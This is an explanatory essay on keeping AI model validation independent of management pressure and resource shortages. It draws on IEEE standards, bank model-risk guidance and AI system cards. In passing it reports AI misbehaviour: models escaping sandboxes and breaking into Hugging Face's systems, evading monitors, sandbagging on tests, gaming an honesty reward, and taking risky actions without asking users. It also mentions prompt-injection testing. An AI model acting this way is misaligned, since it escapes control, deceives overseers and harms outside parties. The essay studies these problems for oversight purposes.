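# Keeping model validation independent of resource limits and management pressure

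## How a model is validated during training and before release

Model validation is the testing an AI developer does to judge whether a model is fit for its next step, such as further training, use by the company's own staff, or public release. Most of this testing happens inside the company that built the model. The testers draw on the same time, computers and engineers as the people building the next model, and they report their findings to managers who may have a release date in mind. Shortages can make the tests shallow, and pressure can distort what testers look for or report. The harm from either depends on what the tests are and when they happen.

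### From pretraining to release candidate

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but is a poor assistant. For example, it may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

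Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters, another AI model, or an automatic check. A training environment is a task that is scored automatically. A typical one might contain a broken program and a set of tests. The model edits the code, the environment runs the tests, and the score is the share that pass.

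A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 also describes how the company trained the model. Anthropic first pretrained it on public web text up to May 2025 and on data from other companies, paid contractors, consenting users and its own systems. It then post-trained the model with reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback.

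During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Each snapshot is a complete working model, so testers can examine it while training continues. Near the end, the developer chooses a release candidate, the version it will ship unless tests reveal a reason not to. Testing snapshots is established practice. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that, before launching GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers several months with snapshots from different stages of training.

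### Data that steers and tests that judge

In machine learning, "validation" also has an older, narrower meaning. Engineers traditionally split their data into three parts. They train the model on the training data, and use the validation data to choose settings, decide when to stop training, and pick which snapshot to keep. They judge the final model on held-out test data, which nobody has used to train, tune or select it.

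The third part is needed because a score used to choose a snapshot is no longer a fair estimate of how good that snapshot is. Suppose a developer has twenty snapshots, each of which would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score up or down by about five points. If these chance errors are independent across snapshots, the best of the twenty will score around 69%. The developer keeps that snapshot and reports 69%, but it would score about 60% on a fresh set of questions because it is no better than the other nineteen.

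Training can also make a test less reliable. If the training environments closely resemble the test, the model has in effect practised for it. If the test questions are on the web, they may have been in the pretraining data, so developers try to filter out test material (the Opus 4.6 card has a section on this, called "decontamination"). A held-out test also becomes a little more like validation data each time a team looks at the result and changes the training in response. A developer that tests every few weeks during training therefore needs a supply of fresh tests, or at least some that the training team never sees.

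Validation in the wider sense, the judgement of fitness, also differs from verification, which checks a product against a written specification. A product can pass verification and still be unfit. For example, a specification might require a model to refuse 500 listed requests for help with weapons. A model that refuses all 500 but gives the help when a user splits one request into five harmless-looking questions meets the specification but is unfit for release, and checking it against the list would not reveal the problem. Nobody can specify in advance everything a general-purpose model should and should not do, so much of the assessment depends on validation.

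Monitoring, unlike validation, means watching the model while it works. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers over every token (a word or piece of a word) that its most capable models process in reinforcement learning. The classifiers are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they require roughly 20% extra computing power. Validation predicts how a model will behave, and a wrong prediction can lead a company to leave monitoring off. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

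### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

Developers test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards around it work. The results can differ. For example, a model may be able to write a working cyberattack but tend not to, and it may have filters that would stop the attack from reaching a user. A developer that tests only one of the three learns little about the risk.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tests of dangerous abilities covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research. Its tests of behaviour included automated audits of thousands of transcripts and reports from staff who had used the model in an internal pilot. Through these, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking the user first when coding or operating a computer. To test safeguards, Anthropic sent the model requests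 that break its usage rules, in single messages and in long conversations, and tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model reads during a task. Opus 4.6 had also become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, an ability that weakens a safeguard.

Success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not bring it out. Bringing out an ability is called elicitation. Suppose testers give a model one attempt, in a plain chat window, to find a security flaw in server software, and it fails. A second team gives the same model a command line, a copy of the server to experiment on and twenty attempts, and it finds the flaw in three of them. The first team would have wrongly reported that the model could not do the task.

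Safety training can make a model's ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses to try scores zero whatever its ability. Sandbagging, where a model does worse under test than it would in real conditions, causes the same problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes responding to sandbagging by either finding a way to elicit the ability anyway or assuming a cautious upper bound. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the elements that company policies share. It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company has met this aim, because testers can always try another tool or run more attempts.

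### The snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without safeguards or harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. It used the helpful-only snapshots for elicitation because they are much less likely to refuse, so a low score is better evidence of limited ability. For tasks in which the model acts over many steps, testers ran each snapshot several times to reduce the chance that one unlucky run would hide an ability.

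Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests, others on hacking or autonomy. Anthropic took what it called a conservative approach and counted every score that any snapshot reached, so many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

This method picks the best of many results, which is also what inflated the score in the example of the twenty snapshots. That overstates a model's skill when a developer is advertising it, but makes the assessment more cautious when the developer is testing whether the model is dangerous. The combined profile may even describe a model more dangerous than any that exists, because it can pair one snapshot's biology score with another's hacking score. The highest score can still be too low if testers skipped the most capable snapshot or elicited every snapshot's capabilities poorly.

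One of Anthropic's thresholds (results, set in advance, that trigger a decision or a safeguard) concerns a model able to replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had chosen benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company relied instead on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate such a job. That is weaker evidence than a score fixed beforehand, and the survey was small and included only the developer's own staff. Anthropic wrote that ruling out its thresholds with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

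Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Opus 4.6 crossed neither the research threshold nor the next weapons threshold. After an internal review, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approved release under AI Safety Level 3, a package of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic also prepared a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. To rely less on subjective judgment, it prepared the report to the standard that would apply if the model had crossed the research threshold. Staff had also used Opus 4.6 to repair some of the tests used to evaluate it.

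### From results to decisions

How a company responds to a test result depends largely on its safety framework, the published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does about the findings. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR finds that such frameworks commonly specify when and how often to test, and under what conditions the company would halt development. Some of this is now also a legal matter. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

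The company makes its commitments in the framework, and the system card is the main public record of what it did. The card for Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long. Companies also revise cards after publication. Anthropic corrected one benchmark figure by a tenth of a point within days, and in late September 2026 OpenAI (2026) added results from updated alignment evaluations to the card of a model it had already released.

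OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides decisions about a model into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, validation results inform decisions about whether to continue a training run, how tightly to isolate the model and how heavily to guard its weights. Before internal deployment, managers have to decide whether staff may use the model, and with what tools. At external deployment, a company usually has more options than releasing or withholding the model. It can switch some features off, open them only to selected users, or add filters first. A result can also lead to more testing.

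Tests during training matter more than they used to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) noted that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing had to keep up. OpenAI responded with a growing set of automated evaluations, plus slower expert examinations to check that the automated ones measure the right things. By September 2026 it had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability).

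### Why testing cannot wait for release

OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

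A rule like this has no effect unless someone tests the model during development. The rule exists because a model can do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI lists an attack on its own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical model. It also warns that even at the High level, a model that could get past sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) or monitoring might leave the company unable to track any of its other risks.

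A model may also be under unusually little restraint during testing, because testers who want to see its full ability remove safeguards. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards as part of the test procedure during the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (2026).

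The first real case under the Critical rule came that August, with a model named Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused some internal work on the model and restricted its access to networks and tools while testing continued. By 18 August, Constantin reports, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest training run on hold and begun to rewrite the framework itself, most of which dated from 2023. In further evaluations, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and chained them together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first for any model. Two days later OpenAI released Astra generally with stronger safeguards, but limited the most powerful hacking features to a small group of testers.

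## What makes validation independent, and why independence is wanted

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed Anthropic's thresholds, and OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed one of OpenAI's. In both cases the company that built the model also tested it and decided what the results meant. Engineers in older fields have long tried to separate those roles and have worked out fairly exactly what that requires.

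### Three kinds of independence, and access

The most precise account of independence is in IEEE 1012, a professional engineering body's voluntary standard for verifying and validating software. An annex to the 2004 edition divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence (IEEE, 2005).

Validators have technical independence when they took no part in building the software, form their own understanding of the problem it should solve, and use their own tools. It matters who chose the method, because validators who reuse a developer's method can repeat its errors. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator its test questions, prompts and scoring program, and the program wrongly fails every answer longer than a page. The evaluator will reproduce the developer's score, and both will conclude that the model is less able than it is. IEEE lets validators share a developer's tool where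 a second version would cost too much, as with a large simulation, but they must first test that the tool does not hide errors in the product.

Managerial independence concerns the chain of command, and in particular who can order the validator to stop. IEEE puts the validators in an organisation separate from the developers and from the managers of the project. The validators decide which parts to examine, with which techniques and on what schedule. They send their findings to developers and managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first. The power to decide whether validation starts has much the same effect as the power to stop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for having outsiders replicate its tests. OpenAI had promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a deployment warranted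 deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

Validators have financial independence when someone outside the development organisation controls their budget. For an AI validator, that budget includes computing power and staff as well as money. IEEE was concerned that developers who control the funds could divert them to rescue a late product, which would prevent the validators from finishing their analysis even if nobody asked for a favourable result.

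Each kind comes in degrees. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades them.

| Arrangement | Who validates | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that the main contractor selects, and that reports to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
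| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the product | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the builders and mainly checking that they follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Most testing at AI companies fits the internal arrangement at best. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their labs, with privileges like those of employees. These evaluators still work for someone else, so they are closer to what IEEE calls integrated than to what it calls embedded.

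The three kinds of independence remained in use after the 2004 edition. Jabatan Digital Negara's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook, cites the 2012 edition and calls for all three "both in reality and perceptions". Perceptions matter because outsiders can usually see how a company has arranged its validation but not what managers say to the validators.

AI validators also often lack information, so a fourth question is who decides what the validator may see. IEEE deals with missing information in a different annex, on reused software whose original documents may be unavailable. It suggests black-box testing, in which testers feed the software inputs and examine only the outputs, but warns that this misses faults that never show in the outputs. It also suggests reviewing the developer's own test results, which it describes as "not a totally independent analysis".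 An AI evaluator is in the same position when a company offers only a chat window and a summary of its internal tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need much more, including model internals, details of the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff.

### Competence, honesty and being outside the company

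Independence describes a validator's position, not their skill. A retired judge with a large budget, full access and no ties to the company would pass all four tests of independence but would not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus was correct.

Calling a validator independent also doesn't mean they are honest, and an honest engineer who reports to the head of product is still dependent. Staff can easily hear a call for independent validation as an accusation of dishonesty, but the case for it is just as strong if everybody involved is honest.

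Working in a different building does not make a validator independent either. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places evaluations on a spectrum from first-party (in-house), through second-party (under contract to the developer), to third-party. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also links independence to having no commercial or contractual ties to developers. A contractor may need the client's permission to publish anything. An internal team may well be freer if it reports to the board and product managers cannot change its budget.

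Both works also list scale as an advantage of third-party evaluation, since many more people are willing to test models than any company could employ. This advantage comes from the number of testers rather than their independence, so a thousand testers under contract to the developer would provide it too.

### Effective challenge in US banks

Bank supervisors had to draw the same distinctions. Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses, and a bank that wants to lend more has reason to prefer a model that rates its borrowers as safe. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It made "effective challenge" a guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can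 identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when validators are separate from developers, when their pay rewards good validation, and when the bank's culture encourages questions. Competence means technical skill and some familiarity with the business. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. Independence mostly concerns incentives, so an independent validator may still fail if they lack competence or influence.

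The regulators wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. One sign that validation had influence was a pattern of cases in which it had led the bank to change a model or how it used one. By that measure, if a team has approved forty models in a row without changing any of them, either the developers are exceptionally good or the team has no influence. The guidance allowed developers to do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and added its own checks.

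The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew its own version the same day. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the need for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But under it, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, calls this a notable shift from the earlier detail on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. The regulators now also accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model, with extra controls, before validation is complete. Failure to follow the guidance will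 not in itself bring supervisory criticism.

The regulators are right that structure does not guarantee independence, a point they had partly made in 2011. A bank can separate its validators on an organisation chart and still ignore them. But a supervisor can check the chart in an afternoon, whereas judging the rigour of a review means redoing part of it. Outsiders who read an AI company's system card are worse placed than a bank supervisor because they usually cannot redo any of the work that matters, so structure is some of the best evidence they have.

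The April guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which acts over many steps. In November 2026, following an executive order, the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for examining banks' use of these systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. The framework also concerns the banks that use AI rather than the companies that build it.

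### The argument for separate validators

The case for independence rests on four premises:

1. The people who build a model have an interest in how its tests turn out, and they share assumptions that can hide the same fault from all of them.
2. Interest and shared assumptions shift results even when everyone is honest.
3. They shift the results of separate validators less.
4. The gain in accuracy is worth more than the loss of knowledge and speed.

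If all four hold, separate people should validate a model. Each of them is open to dispute.

Builders have an interest in the validation result that gives them reasons for both caution and speed. A company whose model helps someone commit a serious attack may face lawsuits and lose customers, and OpenAI's pause in training Astra shows that a developer will sometimes act against its own schedule. But the reasons for speed are stronger, because a delay harms the team definitely and soon, while a missed danger may never come to light, or may surface a year later and hurt people who have no connection with the company. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists too, but they gain far less than employees do from going faster. The 2011 bank guidance described a smaller version of the same problem, in which people who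 use a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them.

The evidence for shared blind spots comes partly from spaceflight. NASA reports that people found problems in major projects such as the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on them. New tools and perspectives, it says, turn up further problems, some of which could endanger a crew. This evidence is only suggestive, because NASA is describing the value of its own independent verification programme and does not say what a second look by the original engineers would have found. A sceptic could also argue that AI evaluators may share the builders' blind spots, because they are a small community who read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and move between the same employers. The builders may still miss problems, so this possible overlap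 is a good reason to choose validators with different training and have them build their own tests.

Checking a surprising result for bugs is good practice, but a team that checks only unwelcome surprises can shift the result, even if the team is honest and every run is genuine. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. A single run will fall short of 50 about 13% of the time by chance. Now suppose the team treats a high score as a possible bug and repeats the test up to twice, but accepts a low score at once. If the runs are independent, the chance of ending with a score below 50 rises to about 35%.

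A rule, such as running every test three times and reporting the average, would fix this example, but someone would have to write it, and it would not fix the whole problem. Elicitation has no natural end, so a team that hopes for a low score will find it easy to stop early.

Separate validators have interests of their own. A commercial firm may want the next contract, and a campaigning group may prefer an alarming finding. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of both, calling them industry capture and ideological capture. Brundage and colleagues propose some defences: auditors would disclose their financial relationships, companies would accept standard terms so that they could not shop around for a friendly auditor, and staff would wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Even so, the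 third premise is plausible only for validators who are really separate. A firm that depends on one client for its income could easily be easier to influence than an in-house team whose members cannot be fired for reporting bad news.

The fourth premise seems the most doubtful. A model's builders know it best, and IEEE concedes that internal validators bring valuable knowledge of the system and that working side by side speeds up feedback. Speed matters in AI because, as Brundage and colleagues note, changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. An outside team that needs a month to learn the system may therefore report on a version that has already been replaced.

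In a hypothetical case, a model's builders miss 30% of serious faults, and outsiders, who know less about it, miss 40%. Replacing the builders with outsiders would make validation worse. But if both groups check the model and their misses are unrelated, both will miss a given fault only 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4). If the outsiders miss everything the builders miss, the figure stays at 30% and the company has paid for a second check that finds nothing new. This supports adding separate validators to the builders' own testing, and how much they add depends on how differently they examine the model.

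The extra checking is worth its cost if *f* × *r* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *f* is the chance that a model has a serious fault, *r* is the reduction in the chance of missing it, *H* is the harm the fault would do, and *D* is the cost of the checking, including delay. If *f* is 2%, *r* is 18 percentage points (the fall from 30% to 12%) and *D* is $10 million, the harm would have to exceed about $2.8 billion. A fault in a chatbot's tone of voice could not plausibly do that much harm. A fault in a model that can break into well-defended computer systems might, though nobody can put a confident number on *f* or *H* for such a model.

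IEEE's advice follows the same pattern. Regulations generally require the classical arrangement, with full independence, where failure could mean death, the loss of a mission, or grave social or financial loss. IEEE considers the modified arrangement appropriate where the consequences are one level less severe. Reviewing the Space Shuttle's software in 1993, the National Academies observed that independent checks matter most when changes are large and deadlines critical, but that deadlines and tight budgets push managers to cut them.

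### When there is no clear claim to verify

All of this assumes that a validator has something definite to check. Cotra thinks this is mostly untrue for loss-of-control risk, the risk that AI systems escape or undermine human control. Companies don't make precise, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers, and a good score on a behavioural test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. She therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature.

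Independence may not settle arguments about a model. Where there is no settled method, even outside validators rely on judgement, so two who are competent and wholly independent may reach opposite conclusions. A company can then hire the one whose judgement it prefers.

Cotra wants more evidence. Outside investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of their findings as they can. Readers could then form their own views and tell which evaluators were thorough and which were merely friendly to the company. Cotra works on such investigations and has a professional interest in them, but the suggestion makes sense on its merits. It also makes freedom of method more important, since an investigator who is allowed to test only the company's hypotheses is unlikely to learn anything the company would rather not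 know. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, however, included an appendix on methods but not its prompts or code, and Cotra expects limited staff time and the need to protect trade secrets to prevent full transparency in other cases too.

Her objection has less force in other cases. If a model breaks into a test server, evaluators know it has that ability without needing a theory of machine motives. A failure to break in is still ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues do build their proposal around verifying companies' claims, but they are also modest about what is possible today. They define four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

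### Hard cases

An internal team could choose its own tests, report to the board and have a guaranteed budget while its members hold shares in the company. This team could count as independent under IEEE's definition, because financial independence there means control of the validation budget and doesn't cover the validators' own savings. It would not under the 2011 bank guidance, which is the better definition on this point because it says validators should have no stake in whether a model passes. If bad news about a model would cut the value of a validator's $1 million holding by 5%, reporting it would cost the validator $50,000. Shares also lose value after a disaster, so they are less harmful than a bonus for launching on time. A company could avoid most of the problem by paying its validators in cash.

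An outside firm's independence is harder to judge when the developer pays it. In IEEE's modified arrangement, the main contractor selects the validators and they report to it, yet IEEE rates their financial independence as rigorous because the project sets aside a separate budget for them. So a developer can pay a validator without compromising it, provided the developer can't withhold the money. A firm that receives its whole fee in advance, chooses its own tests and may publish the results is fairly independent for that job, though less so if it hopes to be hired again.

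A validator may have full authority to test whatever she likes and block a release, but only enough computing power to run the model a few times. If the developer decides how much computing power she gets, she is not independent, despite her formal authority. If she controls her own budget but it is too small, she is independent but ineffective. The first problem is fixed by taking control of her computing power away from the developer, and the second by finding more funding.

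A model may also help to check itself, as Opus 4.6 did when Anthropic's staff used it to repair some of its own tests. IEEE would treat the model as a shared tool, which validators may use once they have tested it for errors that could mask errors in the product. Its exemption for standard tools with a long history of use can hardly apply to a model that is a few weeks old. A sensible check would be to plant faults in the test code, including some that make the model look safer than it is, and see whether the model reports them all.

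*aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of AI graders for the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that a grader trained by the same company as the model it grades will share that model's blind spots and favour its output. The paper offers its own grader as the remedy, so its argument is not disinterested, and psychological safety is only one kind of test. But if the argument is right, moving the work outside the company does not by itself prevent these problems. An outside evaluator who funds her own work and answers to nobody will still lack technical independence if she uses the developer's model to grade the developer's tests.

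## How shortages of time, computing power and staff weaken validation

An independent validator under no pressure to reach a particular answer can still miss faults because she has only three days, enough computing power for only a few hundred runs, or nobody to read the transcripts. Such shortages usually make a model look safer than it is, because faults go unnoticed when tests aren't run. They can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that testers with more time are less likely to overstate a danger, since they can run more tests and put the results in context.

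### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a coding agent deletes files it should have left alone in a small fraction *p* of its tasks. If test runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all avoid this failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model fails in 0.1% of runs, a test of 3,000 runs has about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If the team cuts the test to 300 runs, the chance falls to about 26%. A team that misses the problem will report that it saw no failures, whichever test it ran.

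The formula can also show how high the failure rate could be when testing finds no failures. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. For small *p* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 failure-free runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 3,000 with up to 0.1%. If users give the model a million tasks a day, those bounds allow for up to 10,000 and 1,000 failures a day.

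These figures assume that the runs resemble real use. Suppose the agent deletes files in only one kind of situation in a thousand, but does so every time that situation arises. A team that writes 30 situations and runs each 100 times has 3,000 runs but only about a 3% chance of finding the fault. The figures also assume that somebody notices each failure. If an automatic grader detects only half of them, a team testing an agent with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 78% chance of catching at least one failure in 3,000 runs.

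Large samples take a long time to collect when each task is long. Anthropic found that single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours in the hacking tests that led to several break-ins by Claude models in 2026. A tester who could do 20 ten-hour runs at once would need about two months for 3,000 runs. In three days she could complete 140, which would give her a 13% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share one connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

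Better access to a model can partly make up for fewer test runs. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can get less noisy results if they can read the model's log-probabilities, the numbers used to choose each next word. This helps most with short answers, where a tester can read the chance of a bad reply directly instead of waiting for one to appear, and much less with a ten-hour task.

Developers can test larger samples than outsiders can. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A sample of that size has about a 95% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 18,000 tasks, if the monitors recognise it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

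### Weak elicitation and rushed experiments

The same formula applies to dangerous abilities that a model shows only sometimes. If a model succeeds in 3% of its attempts to break into a practice server, one attempt will reveal the ability 3% of the time, three attempts 9%, and thirty attempts 60%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials of each of its autonomy tests and in most cases reported the highest score. Running fewer trials saves computing power but lowers the highest score that testers are likely to see.

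Testers also need time to build good tools for the model. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to work through a long task. In one test of making low-level computer code run faster, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. If the team had only had time for the standard scaffold, it would have reported less than half of what the model could do. Extra effort doesn't always help this much. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the score rose only from 80.8% to 81.4% when a prompt urged the model to use its tools heavily and to begin by writing its own tests. Testers can't easily tell in advance which change will matter, so they have to try several.

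METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and described its own results as incomplete because it had limited time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR worked quickly, used simple scaffolds, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

Differences in time can also make models hard to compare. Anthropic ran trials in which experts used a model to help write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18.

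| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The experts made fewer mistakes when they had more time. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, but acknowledged that the trial conditions might explain some of the difference. The missing day is unlikely to have affected the safety decision, because the model was not close to Anthropic's threshold, an average below 1.8 failures, but it could have affected the decision for a model that was closer.

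### Early snapshots and missing tests

A developer in a hurry may test an early snapshot instead of the final model. If a test takes 15 days and the developer plans to release the model five days after finishing training, the test has to start at least ten days before training ends. The result then applies to the final model only to the extent that the two versions are similar.

A few days of training can change a model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a snapshot that had not yet learned these behaviours, so testing only that snapshot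 would have missed the problem.

A short check of the final version can reduce the risk that findings from an earlier version no longer apply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did most of its testing on an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 but later found that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the final model can miss deceptive goals, because a model may show signs of them partway through training and hide them by the end. Apollo adds that testing the final version delays release, while snapshots can be tested as training continues. Apollo tests models for such behaviour and plans to offer these assessments, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about scheduling is sound. A company that starts early can test for longer without moving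 its release date, if it saves some time for the final version.

Testers may also drop a whole area of testing. This is harder to spot in a report than a small sample, because a missing test leaves no score or margin of error for readers to check. Leaving something out can be reasonable. Anthropic, for example, prioritises biological over chemical risks in its own tests and relies on monitoring for chemical ones.

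A lack of money can also limit which tests are available. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. His team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. If nobody pays, testers have to keep using the old test, on which most leading models now score highly.

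### When work arrives faster than reviewers can check it

A shortage of reviewers can go unnoticed for a while because the backlog of unchecked work is hard to see. Suppose engineers submit 100 new training environments a week and reviewers can check 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after ten weeks 200 environments are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. Increasing the review team by a quarter would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it.

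Queues form even when reviewers can keep up on average, because work arrives in bursts. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of items waiting or under review is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use. The average is four items at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%. A manager who gives more work to a reviewer who is idle for a fifth of the week may therefore make the queue nearly five times as long. Then either the reviewer spends less time on each item, the engineers use unreviewed work, or everybody waits.

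In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It worried about environments that reward cheating, because a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may misbehave elsewhere. It had expanded its checks from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training, with people deciding how to respond to each warning. But faulty environments began to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

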